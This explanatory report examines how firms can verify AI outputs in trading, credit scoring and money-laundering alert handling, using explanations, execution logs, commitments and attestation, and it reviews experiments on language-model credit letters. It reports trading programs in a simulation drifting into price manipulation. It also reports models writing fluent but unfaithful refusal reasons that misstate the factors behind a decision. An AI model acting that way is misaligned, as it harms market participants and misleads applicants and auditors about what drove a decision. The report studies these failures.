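# Verifying AI Outputs in Trading, Credit Scoring and Compliance: Explanations, Logs and Attestation

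## Financial AI outputs and the people who rely on them

Banks, lenders, brokers and fund managers use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose and place trades, score credit applicants, and work through alerts from their anti-money-laundering controls. Someone has to act on or accept each output. That person is the relying party, who may be a trader, loan officer, credit applicant or compliance officer, and later perhaps an auditor or supervisor. Many newer systems also explain in words why they produced an output. These explanations usually read well, but they may not describe how the output was produced. Verifying an output means checking whether its explanation does so, using evidence that remains available after the decision.

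### An order, a loan and an alert

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies of language-model trading systems and related tools. Such a system takes in prices, text such as news, sometimes charts, and a stored record of its earlier trades and their results. It produces an order, a change in a position or a new portfolio allocation. The trader who lets an order through and the client whose money it spends both rely on it. Either may later want proof that the order stayed within the mandate and the risk limits, and a supervisor may want proof that it did not help to rig a price. Showing that no one intended to rig the price would be weak proof. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays a Financial Times report, describes a Wharton business school simulation in which trading programs that never communicated could drift into manipulating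 prices by responding to one another's trades.

An AI credit scoring system calculates a score from a loan applicant's income, debts, repayment history and the sum requested. The lender approves or declines the loan by comparing the score with a cutoff, so the score matters to both the loan officer who relies on it and the applicant. In the United States, the lender must send a declined applicant an adverse action notice with the specific reasons, and a bank examiner may ask about the refusal months later. In an experiment on credit data from FICO, the American scoring company, Han (2026) found in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* that a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by only 0.0092, but that was enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor who has only the refreshed model cannot reproduce the original denial.

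Monitoring software raises money-laundering alerts when it detects unusual activity, such as a series of cash deposits just under a reporting limit. A system that handles an alert takes the flagged transactions and the customer's history and outputs a decision to close the case or escalate it to an investigator. The compliance officer relies on the closure. If the customer later turns out to have been laundering money, the bank has to show what it knew at the time and why closing the case was reasonable. A declined credit applicant knows about the refusal and can complain, but nobody outside the bank normally learns that a closed alert existed. A bad closure can therefore go undiscovered for years, and the bank's own records are then almost the only evidence.

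### Scoring models, language models and agents

The explanations attached to these outputs come about in quite different ways, depending on the kind of system.

Logistic regression is the oldest and simplest credit-scoring method still in wide use. The model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the products to a constant to get a total *z*, and converts *z* into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For example, a hypothetical applicant has debts equal to 0.6 of income. The constant is −2.0, the debt ratio has a weight of 1.5 and so adds 0.90, and a short credit history adds 0.27. The total is −0.83, which gives an estimated default probability of 30.4%. A lender with a 30% ceiling would decline the loan, and anyone with the weights could see how much each input contributed.

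A gradient-boosted tree model has no single weight for each input. It is a sum of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and one input may appear in dozens of trees and matter only in combination with others. Lenders therefore use feature attribution, which gives each input a signed number estimating how far it moved the score. SHAP, a common method, adds the inputs one after another, measures how the score changes each time, and averages the changes over all possible orders. These numbers sum to the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline, usually the average score. LIME varies the inputs slightly and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. Both methods are separate procedures that estimate what the model did, and the lender then puts that estimate into words.

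Language models generate both their answers and their explanations as text, one fragment of a word at a time. A model may write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain of thought. Explanations can also come after the answer, when a user asks for reasons or a second model drafts them. Nothing in this process forces the explanation to match what drove the answer, and researchers have found grounds to doubt that it always does. A lender can also combine methods, using a tree model to score the applicant and a language model to turn the attributions into a letter. The letter can then contain errors from both the attribution and the writing.

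An agent is a language model set up by its operator to call tools and take actions over several steps. According to Han, it breaks a goal into tasks, fetches data, tracks its progress and revises its plan. One agent may pull an applicant's file and pass its result to another that prices the risk. Han calls the arrangement of these agents a hidden policy layer, because a firm can change the decision by rearranging them without changing the underlying model. A refusal might therefore result from a stale record that a credit bureau's service returned at the second step, and the final explanation might not mention it. In trading, Xia and colleagues note that older quantitative models forecast prices or returns without giving any reasoning, whereas agents write rationales, and that structured logs of each decision are needed to keep those rationales true to execution.

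All this strains model risk management, the practice by which banks document, validate and monitor their models. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers meetings with regulated firms in late 2025. Several participants said that models were becoming too complex to validate by understanding how inputs map to outputs, and they wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Firms have an interest in lighter validation, so this is partly a request for it. But their technical point is sound enough, because nobody can inspect the weights of a large language model the way one can inspect the three numbers above.

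### Levels of delegated authority

How much proof a relying party needs depends heavily on what the firm lets the system do. Han distinguishes four levels. A system that assists only gathers or summarises material. One that recommends proposes a decision, which a person then makes and carries out. At the level of acting with approval, the system carries out the step itself once a person has agreed to it. A system that acts autonomously goes ahead with no approval of the single case. Applied to the order, the loan and the alert, the levels look like this:

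| Level | Trading | Credit | Money-laundering alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieves market data | Retrieves credit data | Retrieves evidence |
| Recommend | Proposes trades | Recommends loan terms | Recommends closing or escalating |
| Act with approval | Submits approved orders | Issues approved terms | Closes or escalates the case |
| Act autonomously | Executes trades and adapts | Approves, denies or prices the loan | Monitors accounts and acts |

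The same model can belong in any row. If it only summarises an applicant's file, a loan officer still makes the decision and can answer for it, but if it denies the loan, the lender has to reconstruct the denial from whatever records it kept. Han writes the shortfall as *G* = max(0, *R* − *V*), where *R* is the verification that the delegated authority requires and *V* is the verification that the retained evidence can supply. The subtraction is schematic because verification has no natural unit, and *R* also varies with the applicable standard of evidence. Under this formula, a firm can create a shortfall without changing the model, either by moving the system to a row with more authority or by losing records.

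Approval is the ambiguous row in the table. An officer who approves forty closures an hour, each on the basis of one paragraph, formally makes the decisions but relies mostly on the paragraphs. Firms are generally moving down the table. *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026 by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial conduct regulator, describes a shift from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

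### How far firms let AI decide

Britain has unusually regular official figures because the Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed firms on AI four times. They published the newest results, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The figure was 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 58% in 2022. The rise is probably real, but its size is doubtful because the respondents and the questions changed between the last two surveys, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), which also cautions that the results describe only the firms that took part. Even the 2024 figure was well above the average across the economy, according to the British government's *Financial Services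 AI Adoption Plan*.

The regulators' detailed figures on agents come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. DIGIT reports that 80% of them had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. The most common kinds help with office productivity and coding rather than lending. Agents support decisions at 80% of firms, execute actions within predefined rules at 46%, and need human approval for certain actions at 22%. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to within the coming year. 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

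The share of firms where a machine acts without a person looking may be higher than 2%. Some of the 46% may belong in it too, since an agent that works within preset rules may handle a case that fits those rules without anyone approving it individually. Questions about agents also miss the ordinary scoring models that have turned applicants down automatically for decades. The 2024 survey came closer to covering those. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 55% of AI use cases in that survey involved some automated decision-making, about a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, and 2% of all use cases were fully autonomous. Those are shares of use cases, while the 2026 numbers are shares of firms, so the matching 2% figures do not show that the level of autonomy did not change.

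Outside Britain the evidence is patchier. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey in which over half of firms were experimenting with agents and about 21% had gone beyond the pilot stage. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a poll of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. All but one of their banks used AI in credit and risk decisions. Of the leaders, 76% expected AI to make these decisions autonomously at scale by 2031, and 63% would accept a model with little or no transparency if it performed better. SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI to banks, took part in the research, so the poll is more useful for gauging what banks hope to do with AI than what they do now.

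For verification, the figures on outside suppliers may matter more than those on autonomy. DIGIT reports that third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that British firms reported in 2026, and 53% of those the firms rated highly material. Many of the language models that firms use are hosted, meaning that an outside provider runs the model and the firm calls it over a network without holding the weights. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they built, compared with 24% for systems they bought. According to Legal 500, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms for highly material systems they bought.

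### Explanations, logs and attestations

Suppose a language model drafts the refusal letter for the invented applicant with the 30.4% estimate and blames an unstable job. The reason is plausible, meaning that a reader finds it convincing. It is not faithful, because a faithful explanation matches what drove the output, and only the debt ratio and the short credit history added to the score in the scoring model. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. For example, "The system read a blank field as zero income" may be faithful and sound absurd.

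The lender needs an execution record to find out which kind of explanation it has. This record contains the inputs, model version, settings, tool responses, output and resulting action for that one decision. Many firms would struggle to produce one. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA reported in October 2026 that some firms using AI lacked a structured approach to testing and governance, which left gaps in auditability and documentation.

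With the record, an auditor can try to replay the past decision, running it again to see whether the result is the same. This requires the old model. If the lender had since updated it and the estimate had fallen by the 0.0092 that Han observed, the applicant would now come out at 29.4% and get the loan. Even if the replay ends in the same refusal, the system may have reached it by a different process, as Han notes.

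Anyone relying on the record also needs to know that it is genuine. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any part of the data changes, so a lender that later alters one digit of the applicant's income gets a different hash. If the lender keeps the only copy of the original hash, it can hide the change by replacing the hash too, so it has to publish the hash or lodge it with an outsider at the time of the decision. The hash then serves as a commitment, a value that binds the lender to the data without revealing it. In practice, the lender usually mixes a secret random number into the data before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash the words "approved" and "declined" and see which one matched.

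A commitment fixes what the lender stored but doesn't show whether the stored model ever ran. An attestation addresses this with a signed or proven statement that a particular computation ran under stated conditions, and another party can check that statement. The signature can come from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement identifying the code it is running. The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data or a hidden model is true without revealing anything else.

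A lender that explains the declined loan is claiming to know the reason, which is that the debts were too high and the credit history too short. A lender that produces a log is claiming that on a given date version 12 of the model received this file and returned 30.4%, and the auditor has to trust the lender that the log is complete and unaltered. An attestation makes a narrower claim that the auditor can test, which is that a model with this fingerprint, run on an input with that fingerprint, gave this score. If a clerk had entered the applicant's income wrongly at the start, the explanation could still be faithful, the log accurate and the attestation valid, but the applicant would have been denied a loan that the lender's own rules allowed.

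## Why an explanation alone does not justify reliance

When a lender's system declines a loan and gives a reason, the reason is a second output that needs checking as much as the refusal does, whether it was written by the model that scored the applicant or by another model. A language model can write an equally fluent explanation about high debts or an unstable job, so the loan officer cannot tell from reading it which of them caused the refusal. The explanation justifies reliance only if independent evidence shows that it matches the computation behind the refusal.

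Few people would deny that an explanation is an output. The claim about fluency is easier to dispute, because convincing explanations might still tend to accompany good decisions, and experienced readers might learn to spot false ones.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. If a bank asks its staff to rate explanations, the ratings measure plausibility. Better decisions by the staff would not show that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words its answer rested on, but in fact highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when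 it is wrong. People using this system do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers.

The way developers train models to write explanations can add to the problem. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes transparency, or understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, or getting useful information out of a model afterwards. In one of his post-hoc examples, one model chooses actions and a second learns to explain them by imitating explanations from human players. Because the second model is trained to match those explanations, it may not describe the first model's choices faithfully, even if it sounds plausible. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may produce misleading ones. A lender would run this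 risk if it rewrote its refusal letters until complaints fell.

A false explanation that convinces its reader can be worse than an absurd one. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons attached to it. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. The same applies to a loan officer, who would at least recheck the file if the explanation were absurd.

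Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss sensitivity, which some philosophers have proposed as a requirement for knowledge. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. An officer who accepts the unstable-job letter because it reads well would have accepted it even if it were false, so the officer's belief fails this condition. Philosophers dispute whether all knowledge requires sensitivity, but a control that would pass true and false explanations alike is a poor one either way.

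*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that an independent check be able to refute the explanation. It cites earlier work on explanation methods that gave the same output after researchers randomised the model's weights, so those methods explained nothing about the model. For the invented applicant, the lender can change the employment record and run the scoring model again. The estimate stays at 30.4% because employment is not an input, which refutes the letter. If the lender instead lowers the debts from 60% to 58% of income, the estimate drops to 29.7% and the applicant gets the loan, which supports the explanation that the debts were too high.

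Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation loses information by simplifying the model's reasoning, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to be unfaithful on some inputs. They want researchers to measure whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or group of cases. For a lender, the cases near the cutoff matter most, because a small error in the explanation can lead the lender to give the wrong reason for a refusal.

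The relying party often cannot run such tests when the model is on an outsider's servers. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that a single explanation from a remote service cannot show the true reasons for its decision. Even when a lender holds its own model, these tests reveal something about a past refusal only if the lender runs them on the model and data that produced it.

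### Six conditions for reliance

There is no standard list of what has to connect an output to the computation behind it. The grouping below is provisional and uses the declined loan as its example.

| Condition | What must hold | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The approved model, code, prompt and settings ran | The lender approved version 12, but version 13 was live |
| Inputs | The data were what the source supplied at that time | The file shows a lower income than the payslip |
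| Execution | The computation ran as specified and nobody altered its output | An employee changed 29.4% to 30.4% afterwards |
| Completeness | No run or retry is missing | The lender ran the case three times and kept only the refusal |
| Authority | The action matched the output, and the rules permitted it | The system refused a loan that only an officer may refuse |
| Fitness | Someone tested the system for this use, with acceptable results | A model tested on mortgages scored a credit card application |

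Parts of this grouping appear in earlier papers. *Right to History* (2026) examines how people who delegate work to agents can know what happened, prove it to third parties, and verify that the agents stayed within their authorised bounds. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that a trading, risk or compliance agent may need to provide evidence of the conditions under which it ran as well as an explanation in words. It also gives a good reason to keep the conditions in the grouping separate, because an agent can be explainable but unauthorised, or authorised but manipulated.

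Inputs contain errors more often than one might expect. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending that uses more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of the entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. Even perfectly copied data may be wrong, because the source may be wrong. *FinGround* (2026), which describes a tool for checking financial claims against documents, gives the same caution about its label "supported", which means only that a claim agrees with the retrieved source.

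Missing records are easy to overlook because the remaining ones can all be genuine. Suppose a language model refuses a borderline applicant in 20% of runs, independently each time. A lender that wants a refusal and runs the model five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting at least one. It can then show an auditor the right model, the right data and an unaltered output, and the auditor could detect the selection only from records of the other runs.

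Whether an action was authorized is separate from whether it turns out well. For example, a client whose manager broke the mandate still has grounds for complaint even if the trade made money. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) reports experiments that checked recommended trades before anyone knew how prices would move, and concludes that a trade's admissibility is separate from its return.

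Identity, inputs, execution, completeness and authority all concern what happened in one case. Authority also depends on rules, but which rules applied on a given day is a matter of record. Fitness concerns whether the system works well, which even a perfect record of one decision cannot establish. Han proves a version of this. If one system always gives the right action and another always approves, each will give the same answer every time it is rerun on the same application. A tester therefore cannot distinguish them by measuring consistency within single cases, and needs at least two cases with different correct answers. Conversely, a lender can have a fair and accurate system and still be unable to substantiate a particular refusal.

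### The verifiability gap in numbers

Han's verifiability gap, *G* = max(0, *R* − *V*), is the amount by which required verification (*R*) exceeds available verification (*V*) for one decision and one audit. The audit is defined by who is checking, the standard of evidence they use, and the time since the decision. On an invented scale from 0 to 1, an autonomous refusal might require 0.8 and the lender's records might supply 0.5, leaving a gap of 0.3. If the system had only recommended the refusal, the requirement might have been 0.4, leaving no gap. The lender can therefore close the gap by delegating less, or by improving explainability or reproducibility, the two components of *V*.

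Han defines explainability as *E* = *ω* × *φ*, where *ω* (coverage) is the share of the material steps that the firm has retained and *φ* (faithfulness) is how closely the retained material tracks what caused the decision. A lender with 90% coverage and a faithfulness of 0.5 has an explainability of 0.45. Retaining the remaining 10% of the steps would raise it only to 0.50, whereas raising faithfulness to 0.8 would bring it to 0.72. If faithfulness is zero, explainability is zero, however much the lender stores. This is a sensible warning to firms that respond to every audit finding by keeping more documents. But Han does not measure explainability in any of the experiments, and nobody has a procedure for assigning a faithfulness score, so the formula is best read as a qualitative claim that coverage and faithfulness are each worthless without the other.

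Reproducibility falls as the system changes. Han adds up the changes since the decision, weighting each by its importance to that decision and leaving out any for which the firm preserved the earlier state. The total, *M*, is the sum of *μ* × (1 − *π*), where *μ* is the importance of a change and *π* is 1 if the firm preserved the earlier state and 0 if it did not. Suppose a provider makes three changes with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and the lender preserved the state before the largest. Then *M* is 0.6, whereas it would have been 1.1 if the lender had preserved nothing. Reproducibility never rises as *M* grows. In this account, the passage of time alone does not reduce reproducibility, so a ten-year-old decision on a system that has not changed can be easier to reconstruct than a week-old decision on one that has.

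Chains of agents bring a further difficulty. One agent retrieves the applicant's file, a second summarises the risk, and a third decides. If the second leaves out a material part of the applicant's income, the third cannot recover it from the summary. Han states the general result in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If *C* is the case, *S*₁ the first agent's output and *Y* the final action, then

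*I*(*C*; *Y*) ≤ *η*₂ × *η*₃ × … × *η*ₙ × *I*(*C*; *S*₁),

where each *η* is the largest share of the information that the agent in question can pass on. If the first agent's output holds 2 bits about the case and three later agents each pass on at most half, the decision holds at most 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25 bits. A yes-or-no decision could have held up to 1 bit. The more agents there are, the less the final action may depend on the applicant.

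The theorem assumes that only the first agent sees the case, so it doesn't cover a system whose deciding agent can open the original file. It also assumes that the share of information kept at each step stays below some limit under 1. But a summary that drops only irrelevant details loses no relevant information, and in Han's own runs the information did not fall steadily as the chains grew. The theorem therefore identifies a way that long chains can fail but doesn't show that any particular chain does.

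Lost information does less harm if the lender has stored the intermediate steps. Han's second theorem gives the minimum size of that record:

*H*(*B*) ≥ *H*(*T* | *Y*).

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and *B* is the retained record. *T* is the process that led to the decision, ignoring differences that do not matter under the auditor's standard, and the bar means that the auditor already knows the action *Y*. Suppose eight materially different processes could have led to a refusal, all equally likely. Picking out the right one takes three yes-or-no answers, or 3 bits. A record with 2 bits leaves a gap of 1. (A real lender would need to store far more, since the example assumes an auditor who already holds a full description of all eight processes.)

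Storing enough bits is necessary but not sufficient, because the bits have to be about the process. The lender could store 3 bits, two of which narrow the eight processes down to two, while the third records whether the application arrived before or after noon, which had nothing to do with the refusal. The record meets the minimum and the formula gives a gap of zero, but the auditor still cannot tell which of the two remaining processes took place. Han acknowledges this and gives the condition that would suffice, *H*(*T* | *Y*, *B*) = 0, which means that no uncertainty about the process remains once the auditor has both the action and the record.

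The mathematics also assumes that the record is genuine. A lender could forge its intermediate steps and still have a file of the right size, and an auditor could reconstruct from it a process that never happened. Han's account specifies how much evidence a firm must keep, but the firm also needs a separate way to show that nobody has tampered with that evidence.

### Four objections

One objection is that human officers also invent reasons, yet banks have relied on them for centuries. If an officer's word is good enough, it seems unfair to demand more from a model. Work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson supports the claim that people invent reasons. Lipton raises a version of the objection when he observes that people may decide by one process and explain by another. He mentions findings that admissions decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised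 racial or gender discrimination.

People probably do have poor insight into their own reasons, but a well-run bank doesn't rely on a loan officer's word alone. It keeps the file, requires a second signature on large loans and has auditors sample the decisions. Poor insight is a reason to have those controls, so it is a poor reason to drop them when software decides. The bank can also rerun a model's decision with one fact changed, which it can't do with an officer. The objection does succeed against anyone who demands perfectly faithful explanations from a model, since no officer could meet that standard.

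A second objection is that measured accuracy is enough. The philosopher Alex John London has defended giving accuracy priority, and Lipton states the underlying logic: if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and an explanation adds nothing. The finance professionals interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) had some sympathy with this view. They saw accuracy as a prerequisite for deployment and a system that gives wrong answers as worthless.

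Someone who raises this objection accepts that explanations do not justify reliance, but denies that anything beyond fitness is needed. I think the denial is wrong, because an accuracy figure comes from testing a particular model on particular data.

A model's accuracy figure is relevant to a particular credit refusal only if the same model made that decision on inputs of the same quality. The figure also doesn't show which decisions were wrong. A system that gets 97% of 10,000 decisions right gets 300 wrong, and each of those applicants has grounds to challenge the result. Raman, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models*, list "accuracy is sufficient" among the assumptions that finance challenges. They point out that rare events such as defaults contribute little to average performance but can dominate losses.

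Accuracy is also hard to measure on the outputs that most need checking. A lender never learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid, and a bank seldom learns that it wrongly closed an alert. The case for judging a system by its results is strongest in trading, where results arrive quickly and a firm that makes thousands of small trades may learn more from them than from any explanation. But good returns do not show that the trades stayed within the client's mandate.

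Rudin makes a strong case against explaining opaque models and would instead use models that people can understand directly. If an explanation matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and even close agreement can mislead. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. She also denies that simple models must be less accurate on structured data with meaningful features. In her work on failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance.

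For credit scoring, this is good advice. Anyone with the weights and the inputs can recompute the 30.4% on a calculator, so it is easy to check that the model was run correctly. However, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" itself needs testing. Researchers once thought that attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights different parts of a text, was inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on this. Lipton adds that a linear model with very many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The sign of a weight can also flip when developers add other inputs.

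More importantly, being able to read a model does not show that it was the one that ran. Han found that a logistic regression with only five inputs could not reproduce some of its earlier decisions after a refresh. Publishing the weights also does not settle questions about inputs, completeness or authority, as the typing errors in COMPAS illustrate. Rudin's remedy is of limited help when a bank wants a language model to read an alert's free text.

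The last objection is that explanations serve purposes other than justifying reliance. Wachter and colleagues list three: helping people understand a decision, giving them grounds to contest it, and showing them what they could change to get a better result. They argue that none of these requires showing how the model works internally. They propose counterfactual explanations, which state how the facts would have had to differ for the outcome to change. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and says that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. For the applicant with the 30.4% estimate, the lender could say that it would have approved the loan if debts had been 58% of income instead of 60%.

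An applicant can do more with that sentence than with a table of weights, and does not need the lender's whole execution record. But contesting a decision still depends on verification. Lipton argues that an explanation is useful for contesting only if it rests on falsifiable propositions and offers a way to challenge them. The counterfactual is falsifiable because someone can run the model with the lower debts, but the applicant usually cannot and has to trust the lender or an auditor to do it. The lender also chooses which counterfactual to offer. A slightly longer credit history would have secured the same loan, so the lender could mention one change and omit the other without stating anything false.

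A true counterfactual can also become false when the model is updated. Suppose the applicant pays down the debts to 58% and applies again, but a model refresh has meanwhile raised the estimate by 0.0092, the size of the shift that Han observed. The new estimate is above the 30% ceiling again, so the lender declines the loan a second time. The lender can show that its original advice was honest only if it kept the old model.

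## Experiments on whether models' explanations are true

Researchers need a standard against which to test a model's explanation. For credit refusals, they usually compare the explanation with feature attributions such as SHAP values. In simulated trading, they plant an inside tip and check whether the model's report mentions the tip. These tests are only as reliable as the standard they use, and feature attributions are less reliable than they appear.

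### What SHAP and LIME measure

Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a 10% chance of default. The estimate is 20% for an otherwise typical applicant who asks for a large loan, 14% for one who has a low income, and 40% for one with both. For the applicant with both, SHAP divides the 30-point increase between the two inputs. If the loan changes first, it adds 10 points and the income then adds 20. If the income changes first, it adds 4 points and the loan then adds 26. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives the loan 18 points and the income 12.

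LIME varies the applicant's loan and income slightly and checks how the model's 40% estimate changes. Suppose the model treats all loans above $30,000 alike and this applicant wants $60,000. Slight changes to the loan leave the estimate at 40%, so LIME gives the loan a weight near zero. If the applicant's income is close to a point where the estimate jumps, LIME gives income a large weight. Both methods are correct, because SHAP measures what separates the applicant from a typical one, while LIME measures what would move the estimate nearby. But a letter with room for one main reason would give the loan as the reason under SHAP and income under LIME.

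Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, measured this disagreement on a public set of 32,581 consumer loan applications, about 22% of which ended in default. Their model combines four gradient-boosted tree models with a neural network, so nobody can tell from its weights why it made a given prediction. On 6,517 test applications, it wrongly flagged 40 good borrowers and missed 364 defaulters, while a logistic regression wrongly flagged 570 and missed 473. This is some evidence against Rudin's view that readable models need not be less accurate, although logistic regression is only one kind of readable model.

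SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ranked those eight differently. The reported rank correlation of 0.43 means that they put 20 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order and 8 in the opposite order. Random rankings would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about 18% of the time, so the agreement on order could be due to chance. LIME's most important input, whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

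The direction of an input's effect was also unstable. Across 100 applicants, the SHAP value for income had its more common sign in only 53% of cases, compared with 59% for the loan amount and 79% for the loan as a share of income. Pratama and Tseng think some of this variation is legitimate, because a model can treat the same income differently depending on the size of the loan. Even so, a language model that relies on the usual pattern will give many applicants a wrong explanation, because "your income raised your risk" may be true of one applicant and false of the next.

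Correct attributions can also leave out something that mattered. A previous default on the applicant's record ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs, apparently because the lender's internal loan grade already reflected it. An adverse action notice based on these rankings would mention the grade but not the default. Pratama and Tseng observe that such a notice may describe the model accurately and still mislead the applicant about the decision.

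### Auditing one explanation

Pratama and Tseng then had a language model turn the attributions into prose. They scaled the SHAP and LIME numbers to a common range, averaged them, and passed the four largest to Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). On average, the top four inputs carried 72.3% of an applicant's total attribution, so the prompt left out more than a quarter of it. The prompt gave the direction of each input's effect in words and as a signed number, along with the applicant's raw data. Phi-2 always chose the most likely next word, so the same prompt always produced the same text.

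Pratama and Tseng check the text in three ways. Membership requires every factor in the text to be among the drivers in the prompt, direction requires the text to match the sign of each attribution, and coverage requires the text to name the largest driver. A program can run all three checks instantly because the attributions are already in memory.

The audited applicant was 34, earned $92,000, rented a home and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model estimated a 94% chance of default. Phi-2 wrote that the risk was high because of the applicant's age, income and home ownership status, and that the purpose of the loan increased it further.

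| Factor | Attribution | Phi-2's text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.3297 | Not mentioned | Fails coverage |
| Renting | Positive | Raises risk | Passes |
| Venture purpose | −0.0720 | Raises risk | Fails direction |
| Income | −0.0569 | Raises risk | Fails direction |
| Age | −0.0092 | Raises risk | Fails direction and membership |

The loan amount had roughly three times the impact of the next largest driver. It is also the obvious explanation, since the applicant wanted to borrow a full year's income. A loan officer who read only Phi-2's text would have looked into the applicant's age and business plan, both of which had slightly lowered the estimate. (The paper says at one point that the model inverted three of the four drivers it received. That overstates the failure, because age was not among the four.)

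Pratama and Tseng suggest that the model's general beliefs about credit, such as that venture lending is speculative, overrode the numbers in the prompt. This is plausible, but one text can't establish it, and they acknowledge that it can't give a failure rate either. It does show that a restrictive prompt and deterministic output don't guarantee faithful reasons. Phi-2 is very small by current standards, so a larger model might have copied the directions correctly.

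### Failure rates for credit explanations

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) measures how often language models misstate the factors behind a credit refusal. The researchers trained a model on German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan applications from the 1970s, and sampled 100 applicants the model would refuse. Five language models then each wrote a letter to every applicant, explaining the refusal using the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. A sixth language model, from a provider whose models had written none of the letters, extracted each factor's value, direction and rank from the letters without seeing the right answers. The researchers compared these with the numbers in the original prompt.

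| Model | Correct value | Correct direction | Correct rank | Top three factors mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% | 99.7% |
| gpt-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 100% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% | 98.3% |
| ministral-14b | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% | 91.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% | 94.7% |

The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and Phi-2's failure is little evidence of how the better models perform. But these rates are per factor, and an applicant receives a letter that lists several. If 100 letters list three factors each and 98% of the directions are correct, about six are wrong, and these could be spread over anywhere from two to six letters. At 60.5%, at least a third of the letters contain a wrong direction, and possibly nearly all do.

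The errors were systematic. In this data, having no checking account, no known savings and a credit history labelled "critical" each lowered the predicted risk. gpt-4o-mini never described these three effects correctly, while claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. Across all four datasets in the study, which also covered employment and education, when a model got the direction of an effect wrong, 86% of the time it presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the adverse decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a plausible falsehood. A loan officer who rereads letters for anything odd would miss most of these errors, because they match what the officer expects to read.

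Some groups received more false explanations than others. gpt-4o-mini tended to name the checking account as the most important factor whatever the SHAP values were. The checking account was the top factor for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so the model identified the top factor correctly for 90% of men and 65% of women. In the employment data, the researchers tested whether the age label caused a similar gap. They relabelled young employees as older and changed nothing else, and the share of correct directions for the most important factor barely changed, from 34% to 32%. The gap arose because young employees more often had short work experience, which the model misdescribed for everyone. Hiding sex or age from the model that writes the letters would therefore not fix the problem. The two most faithful models showed no significant gaps between groups.

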